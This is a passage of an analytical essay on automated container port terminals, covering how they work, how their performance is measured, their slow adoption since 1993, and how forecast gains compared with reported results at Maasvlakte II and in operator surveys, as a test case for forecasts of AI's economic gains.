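# Automated port terminals and what their record implies for forecasts of gains from AI

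## How container terminals work and what has been automated

A container terminal is a site in a port where cranes and vehicles move standard steel boxes between ships and trucks, trains or other ships. One port may hold several terminals, each with its own operator. In 1993 an operator in Rotterdam began using driverless machines to carry and stack containers, and by 2025 about 76 terminals worldwide had automated at least part of their container handling.

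Operators hoped automation would cut labour costs and get more containers through the same land. Automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones, according to the shipping magazine Hansa's summary of *Container Port Automation* (2021) by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body at the OECD. But in *Container Terminal Automation*, Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2022) found from a survey of operators at 32 automated terminals that the operators had gained most of the benefits they expected. The record covers three decades of work whose output is fairly easy to count, so it offers a test case for forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will deliver once firms use it.

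### One container's route from ship to gate

Before a ship ties up, planners choose the order in which to unload its import containers and assign each one a place in the yard, the stacking area between ship and truck. They use a terminal operating system, software that plans where each container goes and sends work orders to machines and people. *From Digitalization to Data-Driven Decision Making in Container Terminals* (Heilig, Stahlbock and Voß, 2019) dates the first commercial systems to the late 1980s, so software was helping to direct terminal work before any terminal had driverless machines.

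A quay crane then lifts the container off the ship. Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis estimate in their online textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy* that the crane makes about one move every two minutes. At a conventional terminal the operator sits in a cabin on the crane, a signalman guides the lift, and "swingmen" direct traffic underneath so that the vehicles line up. Automation has changed this step least, and most semi-automated and fully automated terminals still have a person running each quay crane. A few fully automated sites in Rotterdam, Shanghai and Qingdao have moved the operator to a remote desk, though Knatz and colleagues still class those cranes as manned. Some newer cranes also divide the lift between two trolleys. *Modelling of integrated scheduling problem of capacitated equipment systems* describes this arrangement at Yangshan Phase IV in Shanghai, where the main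 trolley sets the container on a platform that holds two containers and the other trolley moves it from there to a vehicle.

The container next moves from the quay to the yard. At conventional and semi-automated terminals, people drive it there. Many of these terminals use tractors, which need five to eight drivers for every quay crane, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals*. Others use straddle carriers, tall wheeled frames that drive over a container and pick it up. Fully automated terminals use unmanned guided vehicles. Early models had diesel-hydraulic engines and followed fixed tracks on the terminal floor, while the latest run on batteries, navigate by GPS and can reach six metres a second. A basic guided vehicle has to wait for a crane to load and unload it, but APM Terminals in Rotterdam uses a type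 that can lift and set down containers itself.

Traffic is a weak point on this leg because terminals often group containers by origin and destination, which sends many vehicles to the same few yard blocks at once. *Spatiotemporal Coordination of Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles in Automated Container Terminals*, an engineering paper from October 2026, describes the resulting queues as still limiting automated terminals, even where the cranes at both ends have become more productive.

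The container usually waits in the yard for three to five days. In a common conventional layout, the blocks of containers are parallel to the quay, each yard crane has a driver, and outside trucks pull up beside the stack. Semi-automated and fully automated terminals both use unmanned stacking cranes, which run on rails over blocks that are generally at right angles to the quay. The cranes pick up containers at the quay end of the block and load them onto trucks at the other end. Because vehicles no longer enter the stack, the operator can pack it more tightly. One supervisor can oversee three or four automated yard cranes, whereas four conventional cranes need two to four workers.

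The container a truck has come to collect is rarely on top of its stack. Rodrigue and colleagues estimate that a conventional rubber-tyred yard crane makes 30 to 40 container moves an hour but serves only eight or nine trucks, because it has to move other containers out of the way. Higher stacks require more of these extra moves, whether or not the crane has a driver on board. Once the right container is free, the crane lowers it onto the truck. At some automated terminals, a worker in a remote office guides the last few inches of the descent.

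The truck leaves through the gate, where clerks used to check and record each truck and container by hand. At many terminals of all three kinds, cameras now read the container number, and a remote operator can compare it with the shipping document. Appointment systems show terminal staff in advance which truck is coming for which container.

### Degrees of automation

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguishes two kinds of port automation in *U.S. Ports Have Adopted Some Automation Technologies and Report Varied Effects* (2024). Process automation uses software and sensors to identify, track or schedule containers and trucks. Automated cargo handling equipment, such as automated yard cranes, loads, unloads or moves the containers. The two kinds differ considerably in cost and risk. Terminals generally start with simple process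 automation such as automated gates, which can use existing infrastructure and need little capital. Handling equipment tends to come later because it is expensive and may require rebuilding the site. At the time of GAO's study, all ten of the largest US container ports had some process automation, but only four had automated handling equipment.

Terminals are usually labelled semi-automated or fully automated based on their handling equipment alone. In a semi-automated terminal, stacking in the yard is automated, but people drive the vehicles between quay and yard. In a fully automated terminal, both the stacking and the vehicles are automated. "Fully" is a poor word for this, since people usually still operate the quay cranes and do many other jobs. In their chapter on terminal automation, Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis say the labels give only a partial picture because they also leave out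 gates, appointment systems and yard-planning software.

Other bodies define automation differently. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a global federation of transport unions, wrote its *Dockers' Future of Work Toolkit* for its campaigns against job losses. The toolkit divides a terminal into clerical work, the yard with its road and rail links, transport from crane to yard, and work on the vessel. It counts a terminal as semi-automated if one of these is automated and "highly automated" if more than one is. The federation avoids the term "fully automated" because it thinks the phrase obscures how many people a terminal still needs. It also distinguishes automation from remote operation, which moves a worker to a desk and often reduces the number of workers without eliminating the job. Altenwerder in Hamburg, which has driverless vehicles and an automated yard, is therefore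 fully automated under Knatz and colleagues' definition but highly automated under the federation's. The Forum said in 2021 that no terminal anywhere was fully automated.

### Measuring a terminal's performance

Claims about automated terminals use half a dozen measures, and one can rise while another falls. The crane rate is the number of container moves per quay crane per hour. The gross rate includes all the hours for which the terminal assigned the crane, while the net rate excludes stoppages, so a net rate from one port and a gross rate from another are not comparable.

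The ship rate is the number of moves per hour for a whole ship, with all its cranes together. What connects it to the crane rate is crane intensity, which ACCC's *Container stevedoring monitoring report 2021-22*, from Australia's competition regulator, defines as total allocated crane hours divided by the time between labour first boarding the ship and last leaving it. In simple form:

ship rate = crane rate × crane intensity

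If four cranes each make 30 moves an hour, the ship rate is 120. If the terminal takes one crane away, the ship rate drops to 90 while the crane rate stays at 30. Something similar happened across five Australian ports in the second half of 2021, when the average crane rate held steady but the ship rate fell 8.9 percent from a year earlier, according to the government statistics bureau BITRE. BITRE's *Waterline 56* reports that in the second half of 2014, containers handled per hour of labour time at the ship rose 0.9 percent, while the crane rate fell 3.3 percent and the ship rate fell 4.7 percent.

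A terminal's measured speed also depends on which hours are counted. *Guidelines for Facility Operator Performance Standards* (2023) defines one rate that counts the time from the first rope tied to the last rope untied, and another that counts only the time from the first cargo move to the last. If a ship needs 2,000 moves and spends 25 hours at the berth, with 20 hours between the first move and the last, the first rate is 80 moves an hour and the second is 100. Total time in port is a broader measure, and Shipping Australia's *Port Performance* (2026) warns that ships may stay in port for reasons unrelated to loading or unloading.

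On the land side, truck turn time is the average time a truck spends inside the terminal. It normally excludes the queue outside the gate, so an operator could reduce the reported time by holding trucks in the street.

TEU per acre measures how intensively a terminal uses its land. A TEU, or twenty-foot equivalent unit, is the standard measure of container volume, and a forty-foot container counts as two TEU but one move. Yard cranes on rubber tyres can store up to 1,000 TEU per hectare, or about 405 per acre, and rail-mounted cranes can store more. If every container stays five days, a full stack at 405 TEU per acre turns over 73 times a year and handles roughly 30,000 TEU per acre. With three-day stays, it handles about 49,000. An operator can therefore raise TEU per acre substantially without buying machines if cargo owners collect their goods sooner. Denser stacking also raises it, but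 cranes must then move more containers to reach the ones underneath, and trucks may wait longer.

Moves per worker-hour measures labour productivity. Operating cost per move includes wages, energy, maintenance and other running costs, but normally leaves out the cost of buying equipment.

A hypothetical example shows how far these can diverge. A ship needs 2,000 moves. At the conventional terminal, each crane makes 30 moves an hour with a gang of fifteen: eight tractor drivers, four swingmen, two crane operators and a signalman. This gang comes from the textbook's labour comparison, which puts the saving from automation at 50 to 60 percent per crane, so the automated gang in this example has seven people. Automation also slows each crane to 25 moves an hour in this example, and an hour of labour costs $100.

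| | Conventional, 4 cranes | Automated, 4 cranes | Automated, 5 cranes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane rate (moves per hour) | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Ship rate (moves per hour) | 120 | 100 | 125 |
| Hours to finish the ship | 16.7 | 20 | 16 |
| People at work | 60 | 28 | 35 |
| Moves per worker-hour | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Wages per move | $50 | $28 | $28 |

With four cranes, automation raises moves per worker-hour by almost 80 percent, but the ship spends 20 percent longer at the quay. With a fifth crane, the ship leaves sooner than it did before automation, although each crane is slower. The wage cost falls by $22 a move in both cases. But if financing the new equipment for four cranes costs an extra $2,500 an hour, that adds $25 to each of the 100 moves made in that hour, which is more than the saving in wages. A shipping line, a union and the terminal's owner could each describe this terminal accurately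 and still disagree about whether automation had worked.

### From Rotterdam in 1993 to 76 terminals

The first automated terminal, ECT Delta, opened in the Maasvlakte area of Rotterdam in 1993. Guided vehicles ran between the quay and the yard, where automated cranes stacked the containers. These machines had to be closely integrated with the operating system that held all the work orders. Singapore's semi-automated Pasir Panjang terminal followed in 1999, and these were the only two in the world at the end of the century. Altenwerder opened in Hamburg in 2002. Each block in its yard has two stacking cranes of different sizes, so one can pass beneath the other.

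Growth was slow for several more years. Knatz and colleagues count eight automated terminals at the time of the 2008 financial crisis, 12 more by 2012 and about 40 since then. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface* links the faster pace after 2010 to standardised equipment and falling costs. APM Terminals and Rotterdam World Gateway built fully automated terminals in Rotterdam. The TraPac terminal in Los Angeles automated about a third of its existing area in 2014, and the automated Long Beach Container Terminal was partly operating by 2016 and finished its latest expansion in July 2025. China's first fully automated terminal was Xiamen in 2012, and later ones include Qingdao and Yangshan Phase IV. However, operators cancelled automation at London Thamesport and at a terminal in Copenhagen.

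The number of automated terminals is best taken as about sixty, since published counts differ. The Forum's 2021 report gives 53, with around 4 percent of world capacity. The dataset that Knatz and colleagues published in 2022 lists 63, of which 18 are fully automated and one had not yet opened. They attribute such differences to dates and definitions, since some researchers leave out terminals that have automated only part of their site, such as Antwerp Gateway, which has stacking cranes on about a third of its land. Their printed list also includes two Spanish terminals twice and omits the APM site at Maasvlakte 2, which the text treats as fully automated.

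In a later series from the textbook Port Economics, Management and Policy, *Fully and Semi Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2022* counts 68 automated terminals in mid-2022, and the count for 2024 is 71. The textbook's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* has the newest count, 76. Fifty of those are semi-automated and the rest are fully automated, including some the textbook calls "completely automated" because their quay cranes are also automated or remote-controlled. The 76 make up 9 percent of about 850 main container terminals and nearly 15 percent of the land, since large terminals automate more often. The percentage depends on which terminals are included in the total. The consultancy Drewry counted about 1,300 container terminals in 2018, and 76 would be under 6 percent of those.

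### Why ports looked easy, and what a forecast can be about

In theory, a container terminal is close to ideal for automation. Containers and their corner fittings are standardized, so a machine that can grip one can grip nearly all of them. The work consists of the same few moves, repeated thousands of times a day. The Workers' Federation, which opposes most port automation, accepts that standard containers make automation easier than it is with steel, vehicles or loose cargo. The site is fenced and gated, so the operator can keep pedestrians away from driverless vehicles, which isn't possible on a city street. But operating conditions vary, and the Federation lists weather, light, damaged containers and faulty sensors among the conditions that still require a person.

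Easy conditions like these support forecasts of capability, meaning whether a machine can do the task at all, much better than they support other forecasts. ECT Delta showed in 1993 that machines can carry and stack containers.

Operators have automated terminals much more slowly than forecast. A 2019 count by Alho, which Knatz and colleagues cite, found 60 automated terminals and came with a forecast of 200 within five years. The 2024 count was 71. Rodrigue and colleagues expect adoption to speed up once about a quarter of terminals have automated, but ports are still far from that share after more than thirty years of automation.

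Adopting a system does not determine the realised gain, which is the change in cost or output that an operator measures at a site once the system is running. Forecasts of this gain are the hardest to check. Some operators told GAO that automated equipment stacked containers more densely, and others said that it moved them more slowly. GAO looked for data to establish the effects but found none available.

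Forecasts can also cover the whole economy, where a gain at one site may be smaller or come at someone else's expense. Containers carried goods worth about $1.5 trillion in US trade through coastal ports in 2020, but a cheaper crane move saves only part of the cost of shipping them. According to Hansa's summary, the Forum's report adds that when displaced dockworkers cannot find other work, the state pays more in social security and collects less tax. The terminal operator's accounts do not include these losses to the state.

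## Forecast gains and the McKinsey survey of results

Operators have to decide whether to automate a terminal years before anyone can measure the gain, so they rely on simulations and on estimates by managers and suppliers. Several of those estimates and some later results are public for Maasvlakte II, a fully automated terminal that APM Terminals opened in Rotterdam in 2015. In 2017, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed executives, suppliers and other specialists across the industry about what they expected from automation and what it had delivered.

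### Simulating a terminal before building it

TBA Group's *The design and assessment of next generation automated container terminals* (2003) shows how such a forecast works. TBA, a Dutch firm that simulates terminals and sells software for running them, compared three types of vehicle for carrying containers between quay and yard: basic guided vehicles, automated lifting vehicles, and low straddle carriers with drivers. All three versions used automated yard cranes.

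TBA modelled an imaginary terminal, typical of ports between Le Havre and Hamburg, with a capacity of 2.4 million containers a year. One scenario was a peak that might occur for 400 hours a year, with 17 deep-sea cranes and three barge cranes working and the yard 80 percent full. The other was a busy but ordinary period, with nine deep-sea cranes and four barge cranes working and the yard 70 percent full. TBA ran both scenarios with different numbers of vehicles and recorded the net crane rate. All three types of vehicle reached almost the same rate, but each quay crane needed roughly three manned carriers, four lifting vehicles or five and a half guided vehicles.

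TBA then compared costs. It assumed that each quay crane would handle 100,000 containers a year at 35 gross moves an hour, which takes 2,857 hours. With 2.5 manned carriers per crane and 10 percent extra for shift patterns, that means 7,857 driver hours, or about seven people at €60,000 a year each. Their wages come to roughly €4 a container. Once TBA had added capital, maintenance and fuel, the guided vehicle was the cheapest option, the lifting vehicle cost about €1 more per container, and the manned carrier cost the most. A driver's yearly cost would have had to fall below €15,000 to close the gap.

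The figure of 35 moves an hour was optimistic, since TBA put gross crane rates in that part of Europe at 22 to 30, at automated and conventional terminals alike. The optimism doesn't by itself favour automation, because slower cranes would mean more driver hours per container and so a larger saving in wages. TBA's use of the same crane rate for all three systems matters more. If driverless vehicles kept the cranes waiting, ships would stay longer and the operator might need another crane. The comparison covered only the vehicles, so it left out both costs. TBA also assumed that driverless vehicles would need no staff beyond the controllers a manned terminal already employs.

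The model was fairly detailed, with rules for routing vehicles, avoiding collisions and replanning when information changed. TBA validated it with animations and statistical analysis of the output. These checks can expose mistakes in a model but can't show that a real terminal would perform the same way. TBA also estimated that loading ships more flexibly could raise crane productivity by up to 15 percent, but only if shipping lines and captains cooperated.

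The largest omission is the time it takes to get a terminal working, during which the owner is already paying for the equipment. TBA acknowledged that automated terminals had worse start-up problems than manned ones and gave Altenwerder as an example, but its cost per container is for a terminal that is already running normally. TBA Group's *Why port automation fails* (2020) reports that remotely operated quay cranes at a terminal run by DP World, the Dubai-based operator, took 21 months to reach the promised 30 moves an hour.

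### What Maasvlakte II promised and achieved

The first phase of Maasvlakte II cost APM Terminals €500 million and had eight remotely controlled quay cranes, 62 lifting vehicles and 54 automated yard cranes. In March 2012 the terminal's managing director, Frank Tazelaar, estimated that it would be 25 to 50 percent more productive than conventional designs (Cargo Business News, 2012). A year later, in an interview published by ABB, which supplied the terminal's crane technology, he gave a target of 25 to 30 percent above existing European terminals and said it would take a few years to reach (*Pushing automation to the limit*, 2013). When the terminal opened in April 2015, APM Terminals' chief executive, Kim Fejfer, told customers to expect 40 percent (Schuler, 2015, *APM Terminals Opens High-Tech, Zero-Emissions Maasvlakte II Container Terminal in Rotterdam*).

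Those percentages refer to different measures. Maritime Professional's *Port Automation Puts Labor on Notice* (2015) describes the 40 percent as a target for vessel productivity, which is the ship rate. Fortune (2015) reported a pre-opening claim that the terminal would beat other European ports' move rates by up to 50 percent. WorldCargo News' *All eyes on Rotterdam* (2015) describes a belief that Maasvlakte II and its neighbour, Rotterdam World Gateway, could sustain a crane rate of more than 40 moves an hour on the largest ships. Shipping lines wanted faster handling. The head of Maersk Line, APM Terminals' sister company, had complained that larger ships and static port productivity had raised port time on a round trip between Asia and Europe by half, to 18 days.

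A reasonable baseline for the 40 percent increase is APM Terminals' older, conventional terminal in Rotterdam. It averaged 102 moves an hour in the first half of 2014, the highest rate in Europe, according to The Maritime Executive. The magazine calls these crane moves, but 102 an hour is far too many for one crane, so the figure must be the rate for a whole ship. A 40 percent increase would raise it to about 143 moves an hour.

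Maasvlakte II began well below that. Schuler's report from April 2015 described the ramp-up as complete, but in an October release the operator, APM Terminals (2015), called 2015 and 2016 the years of ramping up. It also announced 20.8 gross moves per crane per hour on one ship, below the bottom of the range TBA had given for European terminals twelve years earlier. Some time in the following years, Pieter Hartog, then the terminal's director, called its performance "still too whimsical", and Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Container ports have to compete to favour shipowners* blames software problems. The port economist Bart Kuipers was more positive, telling Erasmus University Rotterdam in early 2017 that robots had made Rotterdam much more productive than Antwerp, but that Rotterdam had lost cargo in 2016 because of teething problems.

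APM Terminals (2023) credits the later improvement in results to a plan that began after a new managing director started in May 2019, more than four years after the first ships arrived. The best published figures compare with those of the older terminal as follows.

| | Older conventional terminal | Maasvlakte II |
|---|---|---|
| Best crane rate | 37.1 gross, on one ship | 33.1, in one shift (2022) |
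| Best ship rate | 215 gross, on one ship | 256, on one ship |
| Ship rate over a longer period | 102, average for half a year (2014) | 157.8, average for the best week (July 2024) |

Freight News reported the older terminal's records before Maasvlakte II opened. The newer records come from APM Terminals' *New record in container handling* (2022), APM Terminals (2024) and VesselFinder's *APM Terminals Maasvlakte II has achieved an amazing record*, which covers a ship that exchanged more than 9,233 containers in about 36 hours.

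By ship rate, Maasvlakte II has passed the 40 percent target, at least in its best week, nine years after opening. But a record week is a poor guide to typical performance, and extra cranes on each ship may account for some of the rise. Eight cranes making 256 moves an hour would have averaged 32 each. In these announcements, the crane rate never came near 40 moves an hour, and the rate in the best shift was 11 percent lower than on the older terminal's best ship. Ships have also grown since 2014, which makes room for more cranes, so a conventional terminal would probably have raised its ship rate too. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to automation.

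The evidence on labour is more favourable. APM Terminals said the automated terminal needed half as many people as its conventional one in Rotterdam (Dillow and Rainwater, 2018, *U.S. Ports Take Baby Steps in Automation*). The article doesn't say whether the operator's own comparison allows for differences in volume. According to a union official interviewed for *A Dutch port demonstrates how automation in the industry could work* (Kenyon, 2025), 600 people still worked at the site.

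Rotterdam's cargo forecast was at first too high, and the port fell short of the 17 million TEU it had projected for 2014. The Maasvlakte expansion raised the port's container capacity by 40 percent, but throughput had grown by only 4.2 percent since 2012, against 16 percent in Antwerp, according to DutchNews' *Rotterdam losing race for container traffic to Belgian rival Antwerp* (2017).

By 2025 Maasvlakte II had the opposite problem. APM Terminals' *Maasvlakte II Newsletter February 2026* (2026) reports record volumes, but also that the terminal was nearing its limits and sometimes took longer to recover from disruptions. Truck turn times were too long in the fourth quarter, partly because of a technical fault, and barge customers complained of waiting. The company is now expanding the site, and Maritime Professional's *Dutch Terminal Places Largest Single Crane Order to ABB and Kuenz*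 reports an order for 62 more automated yard cranes as part of a plan to double capacity. The expansion is some of the better evidence that the terminal succeeded, because the owner had years of its own results before it bought more automated cranes. But an operator with an automated yard also has reasons to avoid running a second system beside it.

### McKinsey's survey

One terminal can't show whether slow starts and late improvement are normal. McKinsey held its 2017 survey in connection with a forum it hosted with Shanghai International Port Group, just before Shanghai opened a fully automated terminal. Slightly more than 40 people took part. They included managers from leading ports in China, Europe, the Middle East, Singapore and the United States, suppliers of automation equipment and software, academics, and people from shipping companies and firms that manage port assets. More than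 three-quarters were senior executives or high-level managers. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* gives these results:

| | Expected from automation | Reported at automated ports |
|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses | down 25 to 55% | down 15 to 35% |
| Productivity | up 10 to 35% | down 7 to 15% |

Respondents thought automation saved money, though less than they had expected. They had also expected it to make ports faster, but thought it made them slower. They considered fully automated projects the most disappointing. They did report better safety, more predictable performance, and fewer disruptions from things like shift changes.

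McKinsey estimated that a greenfield automated terminal must have operating expenses 25 percent lower than a conventional terminal's to justify the extra capital, or else productivity 30 percent higher and expenses 10 percent lower. The midpoint of the reported savings is 25 percent, so an average automated terminal would just about have paid for itself if it had been as fast as a conventional one. Returns on capital at some automated ports were up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8 percent, which is disappointing but far from ruinous.

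TBA objected in a 2020 article that McKinsey "relies on generalized opinion" and gives no illustrative statistics. TBA makes its money from automation projects, but the objection is fair. The 40 respondents gave judgements, and McKinsey names no terminal where anyone measured these changes. It mentions the views of respondents "who had previous experience with automation", which implies that others had none. Its text also doesn't define productivity, although it calls the gross crane rate a key indicator.

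The article's only comparison of crane rates is weaker still. An executive at a global operator told McKinsey that quay cranes average in the low 20s of gross moves per hour at fully automated terminals and in the high 30s at many conventional ones. A drop from 38 to 22 would be 42 percent, several times the fall that the survey found. Location probably explains much of this gap. In 2003 TBA found that no terminal in northern Europe, automated or conventional, matched the rates above 40 that some Asian and American terminals reported, and it attributed the difference to local conditions such as quieter berths and stricter deadlines for late cargo. Not all American terminals reach the high 30s either. APM Terminals' *How did we perform in Q2?* lists monthly averages of 25 to 26 for the company's conventional terminal at Port Elizabeth, near New York.

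Equipment suppliers have a reason to exaggerate gains, so their involvement makes the reported fall in productivity a little more believable. McKinsey, however, sells advice on planning and managing projects like these, and a large gap between current and possible results is good for its business. Its article presents the expected gains a second time as what ports could achieve with careful planning and management. The expected figures therefore deserve more scepticism than the reported ones, though both should be treated as rough.

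### What the percentages mean for the cost of a move

An example with invented figures shows what the difference would mean for an owner. A conventional terminal spends $100 million a year on operations and has an annual capital charge of $50 million, which covers depreciation and a normal return to investors. It makes 1 million container moves a year, so each costs $150. Automation raises the capital charge to $75 million.

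Taking the midpoints of McKinsey's ranges, the promised change is a 40 percent cut in operating expenses and a 22.5 percent rise in productivity. The reported change is a 25 percent cut in expenses and an 11 percent fall in productivity. The cost per move becomes:

promised: ($60m + $75m) ÷ 1.225m moves = $110

reported: ($75m + $75m) ÷ 0.89m moves = $169

The same project either saves $40 a move or loses $19. Even at the best end of both reported ranges, with a 35 percent saving and a 7 percent loss of productivity, the cost only comes back to about $150.

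This calculation applies McKinsey's percentages to total yearly operating cost and assumes that the number of moves per year changes in line with productivity. The last column of the next table drops the second assumption and shows a terminal with enough spare time at the quay to handle the same yearly cargo with slower cranes.

| Capital charge after automation | Promised gains | Reported results | Reported savings, same number of moves |
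|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $90 | $140 | $125 |
| $60m | $98 | $152 | $135 |
| $75m | $110 | $169 | $150 |
| $100m | $131 | $197 | $175 |
| $125m | $151 | $225 | $200 |

If the terminal achieves the forecast gains, its capital charge can more than double, to almost $124 million, before a move costs more than it did at the conventional terminal. With the reported results, the charge can rise only 17 percent, to $58.5 million. Under those results, a terminal with spare capacity does better than a full one because it loses no business when its cranes slow down, but it also gains less from faster cranes. If the terminal achieves the forecast savings but handles no extra cargo, as happened across Rotterdam for several years, a move costs $135 instead of $110.

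McKinsey may have meant the savings to apply to operating cost per move instead of the yearly total. That reading is more plausible because its two break-even conditions should describe the same investment, and they agree more closely if the saving is per move. In this example, a 25 percent saving at unchanged productivity covers a capital charge of up to $75 million. A 10 percent saving with 30 percent more productivity covers up to $78 million if the saving is per move, but $105 million if it is on the yearly total. The per-move reading changes the promised cost per move from $110 to $121 and the reported cost from $169 to $159, so automation still loses money at the reported midpoints.

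The per-move reading also comes closer to McKinsey's figure for returns. Suppose the yearly capital charge is 12 percent of the value of the assets (8 percent return plus 4 percent depreciation) and customers pay $150 a move. The automated terminal then has assets of $625 million, and its return falls 1.3 percentage points short of the norm. If the saving is applied to the yearly total instead, the shortfall is 2.6 points. McKinsey put the shortfall at up to one point, so the $169 figure is probably too pessimistic.

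### Forecasts of how fast automation would spread

McKinsey also asked about adoption, and 80 percent of respondents expected at least half of all greenfield projects over the next five years to be semi-automated or fully automated. Checking that forecast would require knowing how many new terminals operators built between 2017 and 2022 and how many of those had automated yards. The published inventories combine new and converted automated terminals of every age, so they don't clearly show whether the forecast was right.

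The automated share of all terminals can't test the forecast, because the respondents were predicting the share of new projects. Port Economics, Management and Policy counted 68 automated terminals in mid-2022, less than a tenth of the total, but this doesn't show that the forecast failed. If operators had built 60 terminals in those five years and automated 40 of them, the forecast would have been right, and the worldwide share would have risen by only about five percentage points. The change in the total number of terminals doesn't show how many were new, either. The 2022 inventory gives a total of about 800 and an automated share of 7.3 percent, although 68 is 8.5 percent of 800. *Desktop research into historic automation projects of brownfield container terminals* reports that most existing automated terminals were greenfield projects, but that could be true even if most greenfield projects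 were conventional.

Thirty-five percent of respondents went further and expected more than 70 percent of ports to be automated. This forecast has the same problem if they meant new projects, and was badly wrong if they meant all ports, since still only 9 percent of terminals were automated in 2025.

More than half of respondents also expected that, within five years, at least half of the top 50 ports would begin planning retrofits or add automated equipment. That forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because a port would count even if it never carried out its plans, or if it automated only part of one terminal among several.

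McKinsey's respondents were most disappointed with fully automated projects, but Port Economics, Management and Policy finds that semi-automated terminals have spread more slowly in recent years, while the share of more heavily automated ones has grown. Since 2021 the fastest growth has been in terminals whose quay cranes are also automated or remotely controlled. Newer sites may work better than the ones respondents had in mind in 2017, or their owners may accept slower cranes in exchange for lower labour costs and steadier operation.

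## Other surveys and interviews with terminal operators

In 2021, Knatz and colleagues surveyed the companies that ran automated terminals, whereas McKinsey had surveyed people from across the industry. They identified 62 automated terminals in operation worldwide, emailed a short questionnaire to senior managers, and got 32 usable replies, mostly from chief executives, chief operating officers and managing directors. Most of these operators reported the benefits they had wanted. Their answers on costs and service to ships were broadly consistent with McKinsey's, although the overall result sounds very different.

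### What operators wanted and what they got

The questionnaire listed possible reasons for automating, and each operator scored from 0 to 7 how much each one had mattered in its decision. The operator then gave a second score, on the same scale, for the benefit it had realised. Knatz and colleagues report these averages:

| | Importance as a motive | Benefit realised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
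| Safety | 6.28 | 6.28 | 0 |
| Lower cost per container | 5.94 | 5.63 | −0.31 |
| More consistent performance | 5.63 | 5.47 | −0.16 |
| Lower labour cost | 5.38 | 5.44 | +0.06 |
| Round-the-clock operation | 5.16 | 4.88 | −0.28 |
| Less exposure to illness and strikes | 5.06 | 5.59 | +0.53 |
| Handling larger ships efficiently | 4.97 | 4.72 | −0.25 |
| Lower emissions | 4.94 | 5.38 | +0.44 |
| Faster truck turn times | 4.66 | 5.03 | +0.37 |
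| Meeting shipping lines' performance targets | 3.84 | 3.75 | −0.09 |
| Land | 3.63 | 4.59 | +0.96 |
| Trying out or showing off technology | 3.19 | 4.34 | +1.15 |

Two other motives, competition from automated rivals and public subsidies, came last, at 2.50 and 1.72.

Safety ranked first as both a motive and a benefit, and 19 of the 32 operators gave it the top score as a benefit. Cost per container ranked second on both, but 38 percent of operators scored it lower as a benefit than as a motive, the largest share for any item. For each of the twelve items, then, more than 60 percent of operators gave a benefit score at least as high as their motive score, which is the basis for saying that most of the expected benefits arrived.

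The scores are a poor measure of expectations, though, because the questionnaire asked how important a reason had been, not how large a gain the operator expected. Suppose an operator automated mainly to cut its cost per container, expected a 30 percent saving, got 10 percent, and still regards this as the main benefit. It could give 7 both times, and the researchers would count its forecast as accurate. Another operator might have cared little about emissions when it decided to automate, but its new electric vehicles then cut them a lot. Its scores would show a benefit that exceeded expectations, even if it had predicted the cut exactly.

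The wording also changed between the questions behind the two largest positive differences. The motive "limited land for expansion" became the benefit "increased land productivity", and serving as a test-bed for new technology became a boost to the operator's own innovation. An operator with plenty of land could give the first land question a 0 and the second a 5 even if automation had turned out just as it expected.

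Operators also scored motives and benefits at the same time, in some cases many years after the decision to automate. The researchers sometimes had to track down managers who had changed jobs or retired, and their memories may have shifted to fit later events. Five operators gave avoiding illness and labour disruption the top score as a motive, and 11 gave it the top score as a benefit. The researchers suspect that the Covid-19 pandemic, which was under way when managers answered, made this benefit more visible.

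Operators' scores for labour savings averaged 6.08 in Pacific Asia, 5.30 in Europe and 4.17 in the US. No US operator scored labour savings higher as a benefit than as a motive for automating, and two scored them lower. Knatz and colleagues suggest that wage guarantees for displaced workers may explain the difference.

### Semi-automated and fully automated terminals

Operators of the 11 fully automated terminals rated labour savings at 6.09 on average, compared with 5.10 for operators of the 21 semi-automated ones. But the two groups rated the reduction in cost per container almost identically, at 5.64 and 5.62, possibly because driverless vehicles save more in wages but cost more to buy, which leaves the overall saving about the same.

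McKinsey's respondents were most disappointed by fully automated projects. In this survey, however, operators of fully automated terminals came slightly closer to achieving what they had wanted than operators of semi-automated terminals, particularly on handling larger ships and running around the clock. These differences are weak evidence in favour of full automation. When Knatz and colleagues tested the motives of the two groups, only one differed by more than chance would easily explain, with operators of semi-automated terminals caring more about illness and strikes. Five of the 11 fully automated terminals were also in mainland China, and operators in China reported large labour savings, so the higher score for full automation may partly reflect how Chinese terminals scored.

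### How long the investment takes to pay off

Thirty-one operators answered a question about how long automation took to produce a return on investment. Nineteen chose more than six years, nine chose five to six, and two chose two to four. The operator of one terminal in Pacific Asia reported less than a year, which the researchers thought unlikely and could not explain. Answers were similar for semi-automated and fully automated terminals.

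Because the question was how many years it "will" take or "has" taken, the replies mix forecasts with results. The top category, "more than six years", could also include both excellent and bad investments. If equipment lasts 20 years and saves the same amount every year, a payback period of six years gives an annual return of about 16 percent. Ten years gives about 8 percent, the industry norm McKinsey cited, and 15 years gives about 3 percent.

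A few US ports and terminal operators interviewed for GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) were more pessimistic. They said that recovering the cost of automated handling equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment would be at or past the end of its expected life. At the long end of that range, the owner would recover its money but earn no return. These estimates are consistent with the survey, because they all fall in its top category.

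Testing equipment before full operation delays the return on automation. Of the 26 operators that told Knatz and colleagues how long they had tested, 42 percent took six months or less, but the longest test lasted 37 months. The shortest lasted two months, at a terminal whose operator had already automated another site. The researchers found no correlation between the length of testing and the time to a return, although the broad payback categories would make one hard to detect.

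Volume matters because most of the cost of automation is fixed. One GAO interviewee estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU for a chance of a return on automation. Many operators have automated with less. Knatz and colleagues found that most automated terminals handle between 2 and 3 million TEU and that twelve handle less than 1 million, two of them fully automated. Smaller terminals can therefore run automated equipment, but these figures don't show whether they earn a return on it. The necessary volume also depends on local wages and land prices, so a single global threshold is unlikely to be right.

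### GAO's interviews

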